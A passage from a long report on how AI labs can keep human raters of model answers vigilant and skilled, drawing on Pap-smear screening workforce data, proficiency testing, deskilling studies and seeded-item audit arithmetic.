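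A better display may not help either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of AI agents. The existing display listed the agent's steps and summaries of them, and people using it missed small errors with large consequences. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully change their accuracy. A lab therefore shouldn't take its raters' confidence as evidence that they are alert.

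AI reviewers can also check less when they expect few errors. In a test described in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the researchers told it that only 3% did, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. The test isn't evidence about people, but a lab should be careful how it describes the error rate in an AI grader's prompts.

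The rest of this section's advice for AI labs is inferred from the experiments. The simplest step is to mix the random audit sample with items that software has flagged as suspicious. Raters then see more real faults, and they can't tell which items the software has passed. If faults are still too rare, the lab can add seeded items, which have known answers and appear unannounced among the normal work. Airports already do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot one.

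### Raising the fault rate from 0.5% to 5%

Suppose a rater judges 2,000 answers a month, of which 10 (0.5%) are faulty. If the lab adds 200 seeded answers, half of them faulty, the rater's workload rises by 10% and the share of faulty answers rises to 5% (110 of 2,200).

Suppose also that the rater misses 40% of faults at the lower rate and 30% at the higher one. The next table gives the results for the 2,000 natural items, assuming that $d'$ stays the same and only the threshold moves.

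| Natural items only | Without seeding | With seeding |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers missed, out of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Good answers flagged, out of 1,990, if $d'$ is 2 | 80 | 139 |
| Good answers flagged, out of 1,990, if $d'$ is 3 | 6 | 13 |

The rater catches one more natural fault a month, but makes 200 extra judgements and raises 59 extra false alarms if faults are hard to recognise, or 7 if they are easy. That may be worthwhile if the fault could help someone make a weapon, but hardly if it is a clumsy sentence. Clearer guidelines and better reference material may help more than additional seeded items, because they make faults easier to recognise.

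The assumed improvement of 10 percentage points is uncertain. In the cytologists' experiment, 5% was one of the *low* rates, and most successful remedies raised the share of targets well above that. If detection rises with the logarithm of frequency, as in the smartphone game, going from 0.5% to 5% would help about as much as going from 5% to 50%. But few laboratory studies have tested rates below 1%. A lab could measure the improvement by giving some raters more seeded items than others, then using a later expert check to compare how many natural faults they miss.

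Seeding also measures the rater's performance, which may be its greater benefit. If the rater misses 30 of the 100 seeded faults, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 22% to 40%. The 10 natural faults are too few to give such a precise estimate, and the lab doesn't know about all of them. The estimate holds only while seeding continues at the same rate, since the rater would probably miss more if the lab stopped. The exact seeding rate may matter less for comparing raters. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students and found that their scores with frequent and rare targets had a correlation of 0.67.

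### Choosing seeded items

Becker and colleagues' result with Ts and Os is a reason not to seed only the faults that are easiest to make. If every seeded item has a wrong date, raters will probably get better at finding wrong dates but no better at noticing that a medical answer omits a dangerous drug interaction. The seeded faults should cover all the kinds that matter, and the rare and serious kinds should appear often enough that raters keep looking for them.

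The difficulty of the seeded faults also matters. If the faults are crude, raters will catch nearly all of them, and the lab will conclude that its raters miss very little. If they are so subtle that experts disagree about them, raters may start flagging everything. Evans and colleagues chose cancers of different types and levels of difficulty for their mammography study. Some came from mammograms that radiologists had read as normal one or two years before another screening found the cancer. An AI lab could similarly mix easier faults with faulty answers that its own raters once passed and a specialist later caught.

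If raters can recognise seeded items, they will take extra care with those items alone, and their scores will overstate how well they do ordinary work. Evans and colleagues gave their cases fictitious names, birth dates and reference numbers, and no radiologist reported recognising one. They also kept the rate low, because they thought radiologists would notice at once if 10% of cases had cancer. For chatbot answers, likely giveaways are an older model's style, an unusual length, a missing timestamp or a question that has appeared before. The lab can check for giveaways by asking a few raters to guess which items are seeded. If they do better than chance, the lab needs new seeded items.

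The seeded items include 100 without faults because, if all of them were faulty, a rater who recognised an item as seeded would know it was faulty without reading it. These 100 items also let the lab measure false alarms.

The lab should tell raters that it uses seeded items, but not which ones they are. Chen and Howe told their participants about the catch trials, and the trials still changed the participants' threshold. The lab can give feedback on a seeded item after the rater submits an answer, but it should then never show that rater the same item again. It has less reason to confirm every correct pass in normal work, since a long run of such messages would only remind the rater how rare faults are.

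### Removing seeded items from the training data

Evans and colleagues kept their inserted mammograms out of official reports so that no fictitious patient received a diagnosis. An AI lab likewise has to keep its seeded items out of the training data. In the example, the rater passes 30 of the 100 seeded faults and three natural ones as good. If the lab forgot to remove the seeded items, the model would learn from 33 faulty answers labelled as good, compared with four if the lab had never used seeding.

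Even when their labels are correct, seeded items left in the data make faults look ten times as common as they are, and a model trained on them may learn to recognise the items the lab uses to test its graders. The lab should keep the list of seeded items where the rating tool can't display it, and use the list to remove them before anyone trains a model or calculates a fault rate.

Removing the seeded items doesn't undo their effect on the rater's other labels. With seeding, a rater with a $d'$ of 2 wrongly flags 139 good natural answers instead of 80, and those labels remain in the data. A specialist would need to confirm each flag before the lab trains on it.

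## Keeping enough people in practice

Audits, daily limits and seeded items are useful only if a laboratory still has people who can recognise a fault. Smear laboratories have been losing those people for twenty years. Much of the loss was reasonable because there were fewer slides to read, but British laboratories lost too many and are now training screeners again.

### Counting American screeners

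Everyone who reads Pap smears in the United States has to take a federal test each year, so the number tested is a rough count of the workforce. CMS's *Cytology Proficiency Test Results* reports 6,530 screeners tested in 2005, and its *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* reports 3,939 in 2025, a fall of 40%. The number of pathologists who work with a screener fell by 24% (from 5,812 to 4,413), and the number who read smears without one fell from 468 to 183.

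The count doesn't show how many smears each person reads. Booth (2012), in *Case numbers*, points out that a pathologist who reports a single Pap smear a year must still take the test, and the rule she quotes covers everyone who examines smears. A screener who reads 20 smears a week around other duties therefore counts the same as one who reads 70 a day. The count also excludes people who have moved to other kinds of cell sample, though they may have kept much of the underlying skill.

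It also doesn't give anyone's reason for leaving, though the timing offers a weak clue. The number of screeners fell by 10% from 2005 to 2010, 17% from 2010 to 2015, 13% from 2015 to 2020 and 7% from 2020 to 2025. The field-picking machines arrived in 2003 and 2008, but the steepest fall came in the period that includes 2012, when US guidelines settled on three years as the usual gap between smears. Retirements could have produced much the same pattern.

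### Britain closes its laboratories and then runs short

The change in England was much more abrupt. Public Health England's *PHE announces help for cervical screening laboratories* (2016) counted 59 laboratories reading smears. Saeed-Chesterman describes how the programme had merged 48 accredited laboratories into 8 by 2019.

*Change for Cytology*, an editorial written for The Biomedical Scientist during the transition, had forecast a cut of around 80% across the UK. Its author, Sarah May, was deputy chief executive of the professional body for laboratory scientists. She compared the effect on staff to bereavement and complained that nobody had been open with them about what was coming. She also feared that good people would leave the health service.

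The number of slides fell just as sharply once HPV testing came first. The British Association for Cytopathology's *Cervical Cytology Workforce Survey 2024* (2024) covered all 11 laboratories in England, Scotland and Wales. They received 3.84 million samples a year and read slides from 548,224 of them, or 14%. This fits the 85 to 90% fall that Nuttall expected in *Considerations to inform minimum slide numbers to maintain cytology triage screening competencies* (2022), and exceeds the earlier estimate of 70%.

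So few slides were left to read that employers saw no need for trainees. Tweed, Irshad and colleagues, in *The current challenges of training in cervical cytopathology*, recall the assumption that existing staff would "see out the need for cervical cytology". But many qualified people left during the mergers, others retired, and the remaining laboratories needed screeners again.

The survey shows that laboratories were short of staff by 2024. First readings were done by at least 76 cytoscreeners and between 72 and 88 biomedical scientists, who are more broadly trained (the survey gives both figures for the scientists). Laboratories expected 17 of these staff to retire within two years and already had 21 vacancies at the same grades. They had about 27 trainees, so even if all of them qualified, the laboratories would still be roughly 11 people short. Several had moved their checkers, the experienced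 staff who review suspicious slides, onto first readings, although they were also short of 17 checkers.

*Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the Institute of Biomedical Science, reports 60 vacancies in 426 posts, or 14%. The survey's published slides list only 43 vacancies, so the exact number is uncertain. The paper cites a projection that the vacancy rate could reach 28% within five years. In the year to March 2024, 89% of women in England got their results within 14 days, against a target of 98%, and the institute describes smear reading as an important constraint.

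Laboratories can't fix this quickly. Under the British Association for Cytopathology's *Recommended code of practice for cytology laboratories* (2022), training takes 18 months for biomedical scientists and 24 for cytoscreeners, and trainees may not report real cases until they pass an examination. They must also read 5,000 slides. At Tweed and colleagues' laboratory in Manchester, trainees get four protected hours of screening a day. At five slides an hour, they would need 250 working days, more than a year's work, and beginners read more slowly. Qualified staff also have to teach them, and the Manchester training officer was taking some of that work home.

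### What reading machines had to do with it

In Europe, machines had little to do with these losses. Basic, Stacke and colleagues (2026) surveyed Sweden's cytology laboratories in *Redefining Cytotechnologist Practice in Sweden* and found that none used AI. HPV testing had cut the laboratories' smear volumes by more than half. Of the laboratories, 81% had recently lost screeners and only 15% expected to recruit. Among the screeners, 30% had taken on new kinds of work and 19% intended to leave within a year.

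Automation can't explain the English losses either. MAVARIC had recommended against assisted reading, and the current NHS guidance, *Cervical screening*, does not approve FocalPoint for use after an HPV test. AI systems for reading smears are not yet in routine NHS use.

Vaccination and longer screening intervals will reduce the work further. Vaccination reduces the number of HPV-positive samples, and Saeed-Chesterman warns that it also leaves readers with fewer high-grade abnormalities to learn from. Since mid-2025, women aged 25 to 49 in England who test negative have been due back after five years instead of three. This could eventually cut routine tests in that age group by 40%. The number of slides will probably fall by less, because women who test positive still come back after a year.

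Automated reading would cut the time staff spend on each slide but not the number of slides. The IBMS paper describes a model of England's 479,125 slides a year in which the Genius system reduces reading and reporting from 103,151 staff hours to 31,842, a saving equal to about 65 people working at a microscope for five hours a day. The model assumed that accuracy would stay the same and left out the time needed to scan slides and train staff.

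The institute wants laboratories to spend the time they save on training, audit and difficult cases rather than cut posts. It also wants them to keep ordinary microscopes for slides the scanner can't read and for days when the system is down. That work alone would not keep many people in practice. One published estimate is that 2.3% of slides are unreadable. In England that would be about 11,000 a year, enough to give seven people the NHS minimum caseload.

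### Minimum caseloads

The minimum caseload is the number of slides a screener must read each year to stay in practice. The usual NHS figure was 3,000, which was still in the British Association for Cytopathology's code in 2022, though already under review. NHS guidance updated in July 2025 halved it to 1,500. The minimum is the same for part-time and full-time staff.

The guidance turns this into a limit on the size of a team:

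$$\text{most screeners} = \frac{\text{slides a year}}{1{,}500}$$

It also has a formula for the fewest screeners who could get through the work. At five slides an hour, five hours a day and 220 days a year, one person reads 5,500 slides. (The guidance tells laboratories to substitute their own hourly rate, since liquid-based slides are often quicker to read.)

| Slides a year | Fewest screeners needed | Most who can stay in practice at 1,500 each | Most at the old minimum of 3,000 |
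|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| 200,000 | 37 | 133 | 66 |
| 548,224 (England, Scotland and Wales) | 100 | 365 | 182 |

The 2024 survey counted about 150 to 160 people doing first readings, which works out to roughly 3,500 slides each. Britain as a whole therefore has enough slides to keep its screeners in practice, but too few screeners. But three of the 11 laboratories had too few slides to give each of their screeners 3,000, including one with 29 screeners and 60,000 slides. All 11 had enough for 1,500 each.

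There is a reasonable argument for the lower figure. Suppose 5% of slides were abnormal when laboratories read all of them, and 20% are abnormal now that they read only HPV-positive samples. A screener would have seen 150 abnormal slides under the old minimum of 3,000 and would see 300 under the new minimum of 1,500. If skill depends mainly on seeing abnormal cells, the new minimum provides more practice than the old one. It may provide less practice at searching through long runs of normal slides, but screeners now do less of that.

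Nobody seems to know how many cases a reader needs. Breast screening has the same problem. According to *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance*, the United States requires doctors to read 480 mammograms a year and England requires 5,000. The same paper calculates that a doctor would have to read 2,770 a year to show with 95% confidence that their performance was adequate. That figure is about measuring skill, so a doctor who reads 1,000 may be excellent, but the employer would have trouble proving it.

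Booth found no US minimum for pathologists who read smears, and no research on which to base one. In 2006 a group of professional bodies argued in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* that there was no evidence of smear-reading skills declining after a year. They wanted a test every five years instead of every year. They had in mind people who read smears regularly, so their argument offers little reassurance to a laboratory whose screeners have mostly stopped.

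### Did Polish endoscopists lose their skill?

The best-known evidence that people lose a skill after working with AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors called endoscopists search the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to point out possible growths. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software after it arrived with those from the three months before.

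Before the software was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, which remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The review found no other study that directly measured this kind of skill loss.

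The design can't establish that AI caused the drop. It compares unaided colonoscopies before and after the software arrived, and the season or the mix of patients may have changed between those periods. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling, describes the colonoscopies as randomly assigned to take place with or without AI, but randomisation could not make the two periods alike.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections. The two groups of patients differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds. The study did not report how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of the searching. Neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be surprising if the doctors had become worse at seeing them. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science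 Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's alert and searched less actively without it, rather than lost skill. Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. The difference matters to an employer because a habit of waiting might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, while a doctor who can no longer recognise an adenoma needs retraining.

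### Learning with a machine's help

Beginners who learn with the machine may never acquire the skill themselves. To find out, a study has to test them afterwards without the machine and compare them with people who learned without it. Many of the studies with encouraging results did neither.

In *Integration of AI‐Assisted in Digital Cervical Cytology Training*, Tang (2024) gave 104 trainees a course on reading smears with AI. On tests afterward, they averaged 82 points with AI and 68 without it, and they were much faster with it. Of the 91 who answered a survey, 89 said their ability had substantially improved.

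These scores don't show whether they are right. The 14-point gap measures how much the AI helped during the test. Judging whether the course taught them anything would require comparing their unaided score of 68 with that of a group trained in the ordinary way, and there was no such group. The trainees' own impressions are also weak evidence, since it is hard for them to tell how much of their improvement came from the software.

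Anthropic's 2026 study of programmers, by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, had the better design. They randomly assigned 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with or without an AI assistant, using a Python library that was new to them. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without using AI. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. It had finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

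*Brainrot* notes that the losses were in understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, and were worst among those who used the assistant passively. A rater who checks AI-written code needs all three skills. But the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the study doesn't show how either group would have done a month later. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked it to explain things may already have been keener to learn.

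The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was removed. Weaker solvers probably asked more often, which would explain part of the gap. In the researchers' statistical model, how much people improved depended more on how much reasoning they still did themselves than on how often they asked for help.

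Two other studies also suggest that the way people use AI matters. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people handed less of their thinking to an assistant when feedback encouraged them to monitor their use of it. It also reports that assistants that hold back answers can prevent a loss of performance, but that earlier studies had not shown people learning more with them than without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the later, independent work of six endoscopists and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six people are far too few to settle anything, but the finding is a useful counterexample. Software that points out a growth and leaves the doctor to judge it may teach people what to look for in a way that software that writes the whole answer does not.

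### Cuts among raters

AI companies began cutting raters in 2025. In July, Scale AI, a large supplier of labelled data, laid off about 200 employees and stopped working with 500 contractors. In August, GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplied raters for Google's AI products, dropped more than 200 of them. In September, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, laid off about 500 people from an annotation team of roughly 1,500. Covalen, a contractor that works for Meta in Ireland, has also cut jobs.

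As in the smear laboratories, these cuts had more than one cause. Scale AI said it had expanded too fast, and it was also losing business from Meta's competitors after Meta bought nearly half the company. GlobalLogic's raters had been in dispute with it over pay and conditions. But Wired, which reported those layoffs, had seen internal documents suggesting that the raters' work was training a system to rate answers automatically.

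xAI's cut was a change in the kind of rater it wanted. It told staff that it was scaling back general "tutors" and would greatly expand its team of specialists in fields such as science, medicine and finance. The reasoning is easy to follow. When a model's answers are good enough that a layperson can't find the mistake, a layperson's opinion is not worth much, and a doctor or a physicist may still find it.

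Labs may lose some skills when they replace generalists with specialists, though. A generalist who has spent two years on the job knows the guidelines and their history, and has seen model answers that flatter users or present guesses as fact. A cardiologist hired to check medical facts may spot a wrong dose and overlook the flattery. Specialists also tend to do this work part-time. At two minutes an answer, a doctor who rates for two hours a month sees 720 answers a year, and fewer under each version of the guidelines if the lab revises them during the year.

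### Sizing a team of raters

An AI lab can use the same arithmetic as in the smear laboratories to work out how many raters its remaining work will support. The advice from here on is inferred from the smear laboratories and the learning studies.

Suppose a lab has 50 raters who each judge 20,000 answers a year, a million in all, and then gives 95% of the work to an AI grader. That leaves 50,000 answers for people. If the lab decides that a rater needs to judge at least 2,500 a year to stay in practice, it can keep at most 20 raters. No research supports the 2,500 figure, so the lab would have to choose its own minimum and then check whether raters near it miss more seeded faults than busier ones.

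Dividing the 50,000 answers evenly among medicine, law, coding, finance and safety gives each field 10,000, which is enough to keep four people in practice. If one leaves and another falls ill, two people are left to judge a whole field. So the move to specialists makes it harder to keep enough raters in practice, even if the total human work stays the same.

The lab could instead keep all 50 raters and give them extra answers to judge for practice. Together they would need 125,000 answers a year, 75,000 more than the real work provides. At two minutes each and $30 an hour, the extra answers would cost $75,000 a year. That is a small sum for a company that trains large models, and less than it would cost to recruit and train 30 people in a hurry.

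### Ways to keep raters in practice

A lab may not need to create separate practice work. Raters already work unaided when they audit the AI grader blind, and an audit of 20,000 answers would be enough for eight raters at 2,500 each. They also work unaided on the categories that always go to people. The lab's main task is to reserve these answers for the raters it wants to keep in practice, instead of sending them to whichever contractor is cheapest that month.

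If only 0.5% of answers are faulty, however, a rater who judges 2,500 a year will see about 12 faults, so the flagged items and seeded faults that keep raters alert would be useful for practice too. The lab could also keep a library of past failures, much as Tweed and colleagues wanted a shared library of slides and test sets so that each training officer did not have to build one from scratch.

Rotation, in which raters take turns at unaided work, is another way to spread the practice. If the Polish result is real, people can change how they search within three months of getting a machine's help, so one unaided month a year is probably too little. A few hours every week seems safer. Rotating people between subjects is riskier, because someone who covers five fields may not get enough practice in any of them.

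A lab has to keep training raters even while its team shrinks, which the British laboratories failed to do. Suppose a lab keeps 20 raters, 30% of them leave each year, and a new one takes six months to become reliable. It needs six replacements a year, so about three people will be in training at any time. The lab should pay trainees for those six months without counting on their output, just as the British code treats trainees as additional to the staff a laboratory needs. Trainees should also do much of their early work without the AI grader, because the programmers who learned with an assistant ended up knowing less.

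A smaller permanent team will suit many labs better than a large pool of contractors. With contractors, nobody is responsible for how much practice each person gets, and the lab may not know who is still skilled. Permanent staff can also carry knowledge of past mistakes from one model to the next. But they have to be paid in quiet months, and concentrating the work risks losing experienced people. When England merged its screening laboratories, many experienced screeners did not move with the work, and in the 2024 survey, laboratories reported that people still weren't relocating to fill senior posts. Raters can mostly work from home, so labs can more easily avoid losing them this way.

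### Skills that nobody needs to keep

Some skills can be allowed to disappear. British screeners used to read millions of slides from women who did not have HPV, and hardly anyone reads such slides now. The HPV test is better at identifying the women at risk, so paying people to keep searching those slides would have wasted their time and found few additional cancers. Sweden's screeners do not seem to want the old job preserved either, since 93% of those Basic and colleagues surveyed were interested in a wider role.

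Besides costing wages, keeping people in practice can make some results less accurate. If a machine reads slides better than a person, the women whose slides are set aside for unaided practice get a worse reading unless the laboratory runs the machine on them afterwards. An AI lab can likewise run its automated grader on practice items after the rater has finished, and use the grader's label wherever the grader has proved more reliable.

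The endoscopists are a harder case. Their unaided detection rate matters because the software can break down or miss a growth, and a doctor who searches only where it points will miss the same growths. If the software were always available, the unaided rate would matter less than the rate with its help.

Which skills raters need to keep depends largely on whether the lab has another way to catch errors. They don't need to stay good at checking sums or judging whether code runs, because a program can do both. A lab could probably also let raters lose the skill of choosing the more fluent of two answers. It has much more reason to keep people who can judge a medical answer without seeing the grader's rating, or who can tell when the guidelines no longer fit new cases. Without those skills, the lab would have no independent way to find out that its grader was wrong, and British laboratories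 found that rebuilding a skill can take a couple of years.

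## Testing each person's competence

Each year, the United States individually tests everyone who reads Pap smears, because reading enough slides keeps screeners in practice but doesn't show how well they read. The test can find people who struggle with clear-cut slides, but it is too short to judge most individuals reliably.

### Ten slides in two hours

The examinee has two hours to read ten glass slides and needs a score of at least 90%. The federal rule, published in eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty for Laboratories Performing Tests*, sets out what happens after a lower score:

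1. The person takes a second ten-slide test within 45 days.
2. After a second failure, the laboratory must retrain the person and have someone re-examine every Pap smear the person reads from then on. The person next takes a 20-slide test, with a limit of four hours.
3. After a third failure, the person must stop reading Pap smears immediately. To return, they need at least 35 hours of formal training and a pass on another 20-slide test.

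A laboratory that ignores these steps can lose its permission to read Pap smears.

For each slide, the examinee chooses one of four answers. The table gives the points from the scoring rules in eCFR. Where there are two numbers, the first is for screeners and the second for pathologists.

| Correct answer | Examinee answers "unsatisfactory" | "Normal" | "Low-grade" | "High-grade or cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
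| Unsatisfactory (unreadable) | 10 | 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Normal | 5 | 10 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| Low-grade | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 / 5 |
| High-grade or cancer | 0 | −5 | 10 / 5 | 10 |

Someone who gets nine slides right but calls a high-grade slide normal scores 90 − 5 = 85, so this one mistake is enough to fail the test. The same is true of the 20-slide test, where a correct answer earns 5 points and this mistake deducts 10.

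The test deducts fewer points for false alarms. A screener can call two normal slides abnormal and still pass with 90, because in ordinary work a pathologist would check those slides. A pathologist can make that mistake only once and still pass, because a pathologist's reading is final.

### Why the test took until 2005

Congress required the test in 1988, and the detailed rules followed in 1992, but hardly anyone had enough slides to run it. Three pathologists must agree on the answer for every test slide, and a biopsy must confirm each abnormal one. According to CMS, a national programme needed an estimated 26,000 such slides. When the government invited bids to collect them in 1993, it received none. Wisconsin gave up its programme because it couldn't find enough slides for a single state. Maryland began testing in 1995 but had too few slides to test the whole country.

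Two consumer groups sued over the test's time limit of two hours for ten slides. The law called for testing under normal working conditions as far as practicable, and five slides an hour is much slower than the 12.5 an hour allowed by the daily ceiling of 100. A judge agreed with the groups in 1995, and the government proposed cutting the time to 45 minutes. Nearly all of the roughly 760 comments opposed the change. After an appeal, the government kept the two-hour limit, arguing that 100 slides a day was a maximum and that test sets contained more abnormal slides than ordinary work.

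Professional bodies were also reluctant. CMS's presentation *National Cytology Proficiency Testing Update* (2005) listed a "lack of enthusiasm" among possible organisers as one cause of the delay. The Midwest Institute for Medical Education received approval for a national programme in 2004 and began testing in February 2005.

The House of Representatives voted that December to suspend the test for a year, and in 2008 it voted to replace the test with continuing education. The Senate acted on neither bill. In 2009 CMS proposed testing people on 20 slides every two years, without automatic failure. Most of the 6,503 comments asked for an education programme instead, which the law didn't allow. CMS withdrew the proposal, as its *Cytology Proficiency Testing* explains, and the 1992 rules still apply.

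### Who fails

The table uses CMS counts for 2005 and 2008 and CMS counts for 2025. It covers first attempts only.

| Group | Failed in 2005 | Failed in 2008 | Failed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 447 of 6,530 (7%) | 168 of 6,184 (3%) | 118 of 3,939 (3%) |
| Pathologists who work with a screener | 570 of 5,812 (10%) | 165 of 5,742 (3%) | 143 of 4,413 (3%) |
| Pathologists who work without one | 156 of 468 (33%) | 47 of 442 (11%) | 29 of 183 (16%) |

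Pathologists who work without a screener have always done worst. They may have less practice at searching a slide that nobody has screened first. A member of the federal advisory committee, quoted in *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Advisory Committee Summary Report* (2006), said that many pathologists might do this only rarely, even as little as one day a year. The scoring also puts them at a disadvantage. *Gynecologic cytology proficiency testing failures* (2011) reviewed 37,029 first attempts over four years and found that false alarms were common in this group's failures. More of these pathologists would have passed under the screeners' scoring. Among screeners, three quarters of failures were automatic.

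Pathologists who work with a screener may choose a test set that a screener in their laboratory has already read. According to CMS's *Informational Supplement* (2006), the screener's diagnosis comes with the slides. This advantage makes their scores hard to compare with anyone else's, because the scores measure the pathologist and screener together. That is reasonable for pathologists who always work in a team, but it doesn't show how well they would read alone or whether they would catch the screener's mistakes.

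Some members of the advisory committee thought that many pathologists "rubber stamp" the screener's answer. One test organiser told them that the pathologist and screener gave the same answer 90% of the time. But two careful readers working independently would also agree about that often if each were right on 95% of slides, since both would be right on about 90% (0.95 × 0.95).

### How much ten slides can show

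Suppose a reader has the same chance, $p$, of getting each slide right, and passes with at least nine correct out of ten. Ignoring partial credit and the automatic failure, the chance of passing is

$$p^{10} + 10p^9(1-p)$$

A good reader who is right 95% of the time fails the test about 9% of the time. A weak reader who is right 80% of the time passes it 38% of the time. The next table shows how longer tests with the same 90% pass mark would perform.

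| Slides in the test | Good readers (95% right) who fail | Weak readers (80% right) who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 38% |
| 20 | 8% | 21% |
| 40 | 5% | 8% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.6% |

Doubling the test to 20 slides catches many more weak readers but hardly helps good ones. The College of American Pathologists, which runs one of the tests, made this point to the government in 2009. The College said in CAP Today's *On cytology PT, CAP enlightens CMS* (2009) that measuring competence properly would take at least 100 slides.

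Most people who fail may be good readers, because there are more of them. If 50 of 1,000 readers are weak, about 31 of them will fail and 19 will pass, while about 82 of the 950 good readers will fail. George Nagy, a pathologist who helped run New York's test, told the advisory committee that passing a weak reader is the worse mistake, since a good reader who fails will probably pass the retest. But retests help weak readers too. A weak reader who takes two ten-slide tests and one 20-slide test has a 69% chance of passing at least one.

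The test provides even less evidence about high-grade slides, which matter most. A ten-slide set may contain only one, and a screener who misses 30% of such slides has a 70% chance of getting it right.

Nagy suggested testing people on 40 to 60 slides when they enter the profession and then every five to ten years. The committee thought such long tests would be hard to organise. Adding up each person's answers over several years would improve the test without using any more slides. Three yearly tests would give 30 answers per person, and a 90% pass mark on the total would fail about 6% of good readers and pass 12% of weak ones.

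### Ambiguous slides and artificial conditions

Professional bodies also objected that some test slides had no clear answer. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* describes a workshop in which 92% and 94% of examinees gave the official answer for two low-grade slides, but only 67% for a third. An examinee's result could therefore depend on which of these slides the test included.

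The professional bodies wanted field validation, in which many working readers try each slide before it counts towards anyone's score. In one such programme, at least 90% of readers had to put the slide in the right broad group. Experts had already agreed on every slide, but more than half of the unsatisfactory slides failed the programme's criteria, as did 9% of high-grade conventional smears and 18% of high-grade slides made with one liquid-based method.

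From 2006, all test sets were field-validated, which probably helps explain why failures fell so quickly. But people were also getting used to the test, and many had presumably studied for it. Some who failed may have stopped reading Pap smears. *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* shows that only 132 of the 156 pathologists without a screener who failed in 2005 took the second test. The counts don't show how much each cause contributed, so the fall in failures is weak evidence that people became better readers.

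Critics also complained that examinees couldn't consult colleagues or reference books, as they would in normal work. Laboratories that used reading machines had to test people without the machines. Professional bodies wanted to test whole laboratories instead, but the law required individual testing. CMS added that a single score for each laboratory would probably hide weak groups, such as the pathologists in Maryland who worked without screeners.

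A government study of 85 people, mostly screeners, provides the most direct evidence on whether the test reflects ordinary work. For each person, researchers rescreened 500 slides that the person had already read, then compared the results with the person's score on a ten-slide test. The correlation was moderate, so the test measures something relevant to the job, but not precisely enough to settle whether one person is competent. The correlation might have been higher if the answers for the 500 slides had come from agreement among three pathologists, as the answers for test slides do.

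Crothers, Blond and Chmara (2014) report that more than 99% of people pass the test within three attempts, and infer that most readers are proficient. But a weak reader has a 69% chance of passing within three attempts, so the first-attempt results are better evidence. About 62% of weak readers should fail their first test. If only 3% of all screeners fail theirs, at most about 5% of screeners can be that weak, at least on clear slides under test conditions. Crothers and colleagues also found no solid evidence that the test has improved patients' care.

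### A two-hour test for raters

The advice for AI labs in the rest of this section is an inference from the smear test and the arithmetic.

Chatbot answers are much easier to copy than glass slides, so a lab can give a longer test. At two minutes an answer, a rater can judge 60 in two hours. If half the answers are faulty, the lab can measure misses and false alarms separately. If it passed raters who missed no more than five of the 30 faults, it would fail about 7% of raters who normally miss 10% of such faults and pass about 8% of those who normally miss 30%. The lab also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a rater could pass by flagging everything.

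An entry test of this length would be reasonable for anyone whose labels go into training or who audits an AI grader. It should use the same guidelines and rating tool as the job, and applicants should have time to practise with both beforehand. Otherwise the lab may reject people who judge answers well but are slow to learn its software.

After that, the lab could give each rater 15 test answers every three months and add up the results over a year. It would have the same 60 answers per person without taking anyone off work for two hours, and could notice a sudden decline sooner. The test answers should cover recent changes to the guidelines. If a change is large, the lab should start a new total, because earlier results would be weak evidence of whether the rater understands the new rule.

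Faults are far more common in such a test than in routine work, and raters know they are being tested. The score therefore shows whether they can recognise a fault, while seeded items better show whether they do so in routine work.

A short test can reveal a lot about a team, even if it doesn't measure each rater very precisely. If 50 raters each judge the same 15 answers, the lab has 750 judgements. If 35 of the 50 miss the same dangerous drug interaction, the lab has probably found a gap in its training or guidelines.

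### When experts disagree about the answer

The competence test for Pap smear readers avoids some disagreements by leaving out hard cases. Its four answers don't include ASC-US or ASC-H, the grades for doubtful changes, although readers must use both in ordinary work. Field validation removes more of the difficult slides. This makes the scoring fairer, but a high score is weak evidence of how well someone handles doubtful cells.

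Raters' work contains many more doubtful cases. If two experts choosing between a pair of answers agreed 73% of the time, as the InstructGPT raters did, three experts would all agree on only about 60% of the pairs. To see why, call the share of unanimous pairs $u$. Three experts make three comparisons with one another. All three comparisons match if the experts are unanimous, and exactly one matches if they split two to one. The average number of matches is therefore

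$$3u + (1-u) = 3 \times 0.73$$

which gives $u \approx 0.6$. A lab that required unanimity would throw out two fifths of its test items, including most of those on which a rater's judgement matters.

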